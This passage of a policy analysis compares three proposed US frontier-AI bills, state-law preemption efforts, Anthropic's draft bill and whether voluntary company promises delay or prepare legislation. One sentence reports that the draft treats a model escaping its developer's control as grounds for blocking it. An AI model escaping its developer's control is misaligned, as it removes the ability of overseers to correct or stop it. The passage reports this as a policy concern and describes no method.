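The bills that followed the accord were stronger, which suggests that it had not satisfied Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier models that legislators had proposed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
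|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a release | The government | The government, by refusing the approval that every advanced model would need | The commerce secretary |
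| Standard a model must meet | No binding federal standard | Whatever approval requires | Government safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of these. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally and again before release, which addresses Apollo's concern about internal use. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, so a company such as Hugging Face would have a clearer claim. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

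The bill would give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other duties would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those duties would begin in December 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this wait the bill's biggest problem. Even the strictest federal proposal would leave the public relying on state laws and voluntary measures until then.

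The idea of placing evaluators inside AI companies moved quickly from a company promise to proposed legislation. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised outsiders employee-like access to OpenAI. The next day, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere. This supports the view that voluntary measures prepare law, although legislators borrowed the idea before anyone had tested it. The pilots at OpenAI and Anthropic can still improve the bills. For example, Apollo's complaint about its narrow assignment is a good reason for a statute to let the evaluator decide what to examine.

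Jacobs used the companies' promises as an argument for legislation. "No industry gets to police itself," she said when the sponsors published an outline in November. She added that the bill was designed so that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Weak promises can evidently prompt some legislators to regulate.

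But these bills are still a long way from becoming law. Of the three, only SAFE has support from both parties, and only one Republican backs it. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), but Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. The elections and the summer's break-ins also probably did more than the accord to strengthen the bills.

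### Laws that override other laws

Congress can also delay strict rules by passing a weak law that overrides stronger state laws. In 2025, Republicans tried to bar states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, without replacing them with federal safety rules. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Commerce Committee tied the plan to federal broadband money after it ran into trouble with the Senate's budget procedures. The Senate removed the plan that July by 99 votes to 1.

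The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, offered more in return. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day. It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, though states could still have regulated how people use the models. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

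The fines in that draft were much larger than California's, so replacing one set of framework rules with the other might not have weakened them. The greater loss would have been the states' freedom to go further. California and New York had acted while Congress had not, and under the draft they would have had to wait three years to respond to a new danger from the way companies develop AI.

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan and others, would also have overridden state laws on frontier models. The revised version wouldn't override stronger state laws, and neither would the other two bills. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill, so dropping the override may have lost it Republican support.

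Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

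Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes several objections to the draft bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, which would encourage them to compete by offering easy audits. A court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users, but wouldn't have to consider the harm of failing to block it. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Hashim approves of the draft's provisions on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research, but thinks the bill could still delay stronger regulation for years.

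Maxwell and colleagues' argument about voluntary measures also applies to weak laws. In the example, companies stopped a campaign by offering protection worth 6. A weak law offering the same protection would stop it just as well, and might last longer, because legislators could say they had dealt with the problem. So a company that supports regulation may still be trying to delay stricter rules. Anthropic's spokesperson described the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". But even a weak law would give a later Congress something to amend.

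The model treats companies as if they acted together, but they lobby against one another. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic asked for changes and then decided the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that campaigns against state regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

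In 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules while its president helped fund a campaign against state rules. Those positions are compatible if the aim is a single national law. They are also what one would expect from a company that wanted the weakest law it could get, so OpenAI's lobbying record is consistent with either delaying law or preparing it.

### If companies had promised nothing

Comparing governments is the best available way to judge whether developers' promises have delayed action by Congress since 2023, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without them. The same few developers made much the same promises to every government, yet the European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed laws and Congress didn't. Promises alone therefore can't explain why Congress failed to act. Its divisions and a president who opposed regulation are more likely causes.

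This comparison has limits. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years before the first White House commitments, and California may have acted partly because Congress hadn't. The comparison also can't show whether promises made all the laws weaker, because the companies promised something to every government.

The evidence that voluntary measures prepare law is firmer because it is visible in the laws themselves. SB 53 requires companies to describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, their safeguards and their security, much as developers' frameworks already did. Legislators probably couldn't have written those requirements so quickly without examples. The case for delay rests on experiments about other industries and on the possibility that stricter laws would have passed without voluntary measures. That possibility deserves to be taken seriously, but the legislature still sent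 the governor a strict bill, SB 1047, a year after the White House commitments and months after the Seoul promise.

Legislators' explanations would be better evidence. If opponents of the three federal bills argue in 2027 that the accord has made a law unnecessary, the accord is probably causing some delay. If they object mainly to the cost or to competition with China, they would probably have opposed the bills even without the accord.

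California's legislators have shown that a modest law needn't end the demand for more regulation. On the first day of the new session in December 2026, they introduced bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight of frontier developers. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), some of those rules could conflict with the Great American AI Act if Congress passed it as drafted.
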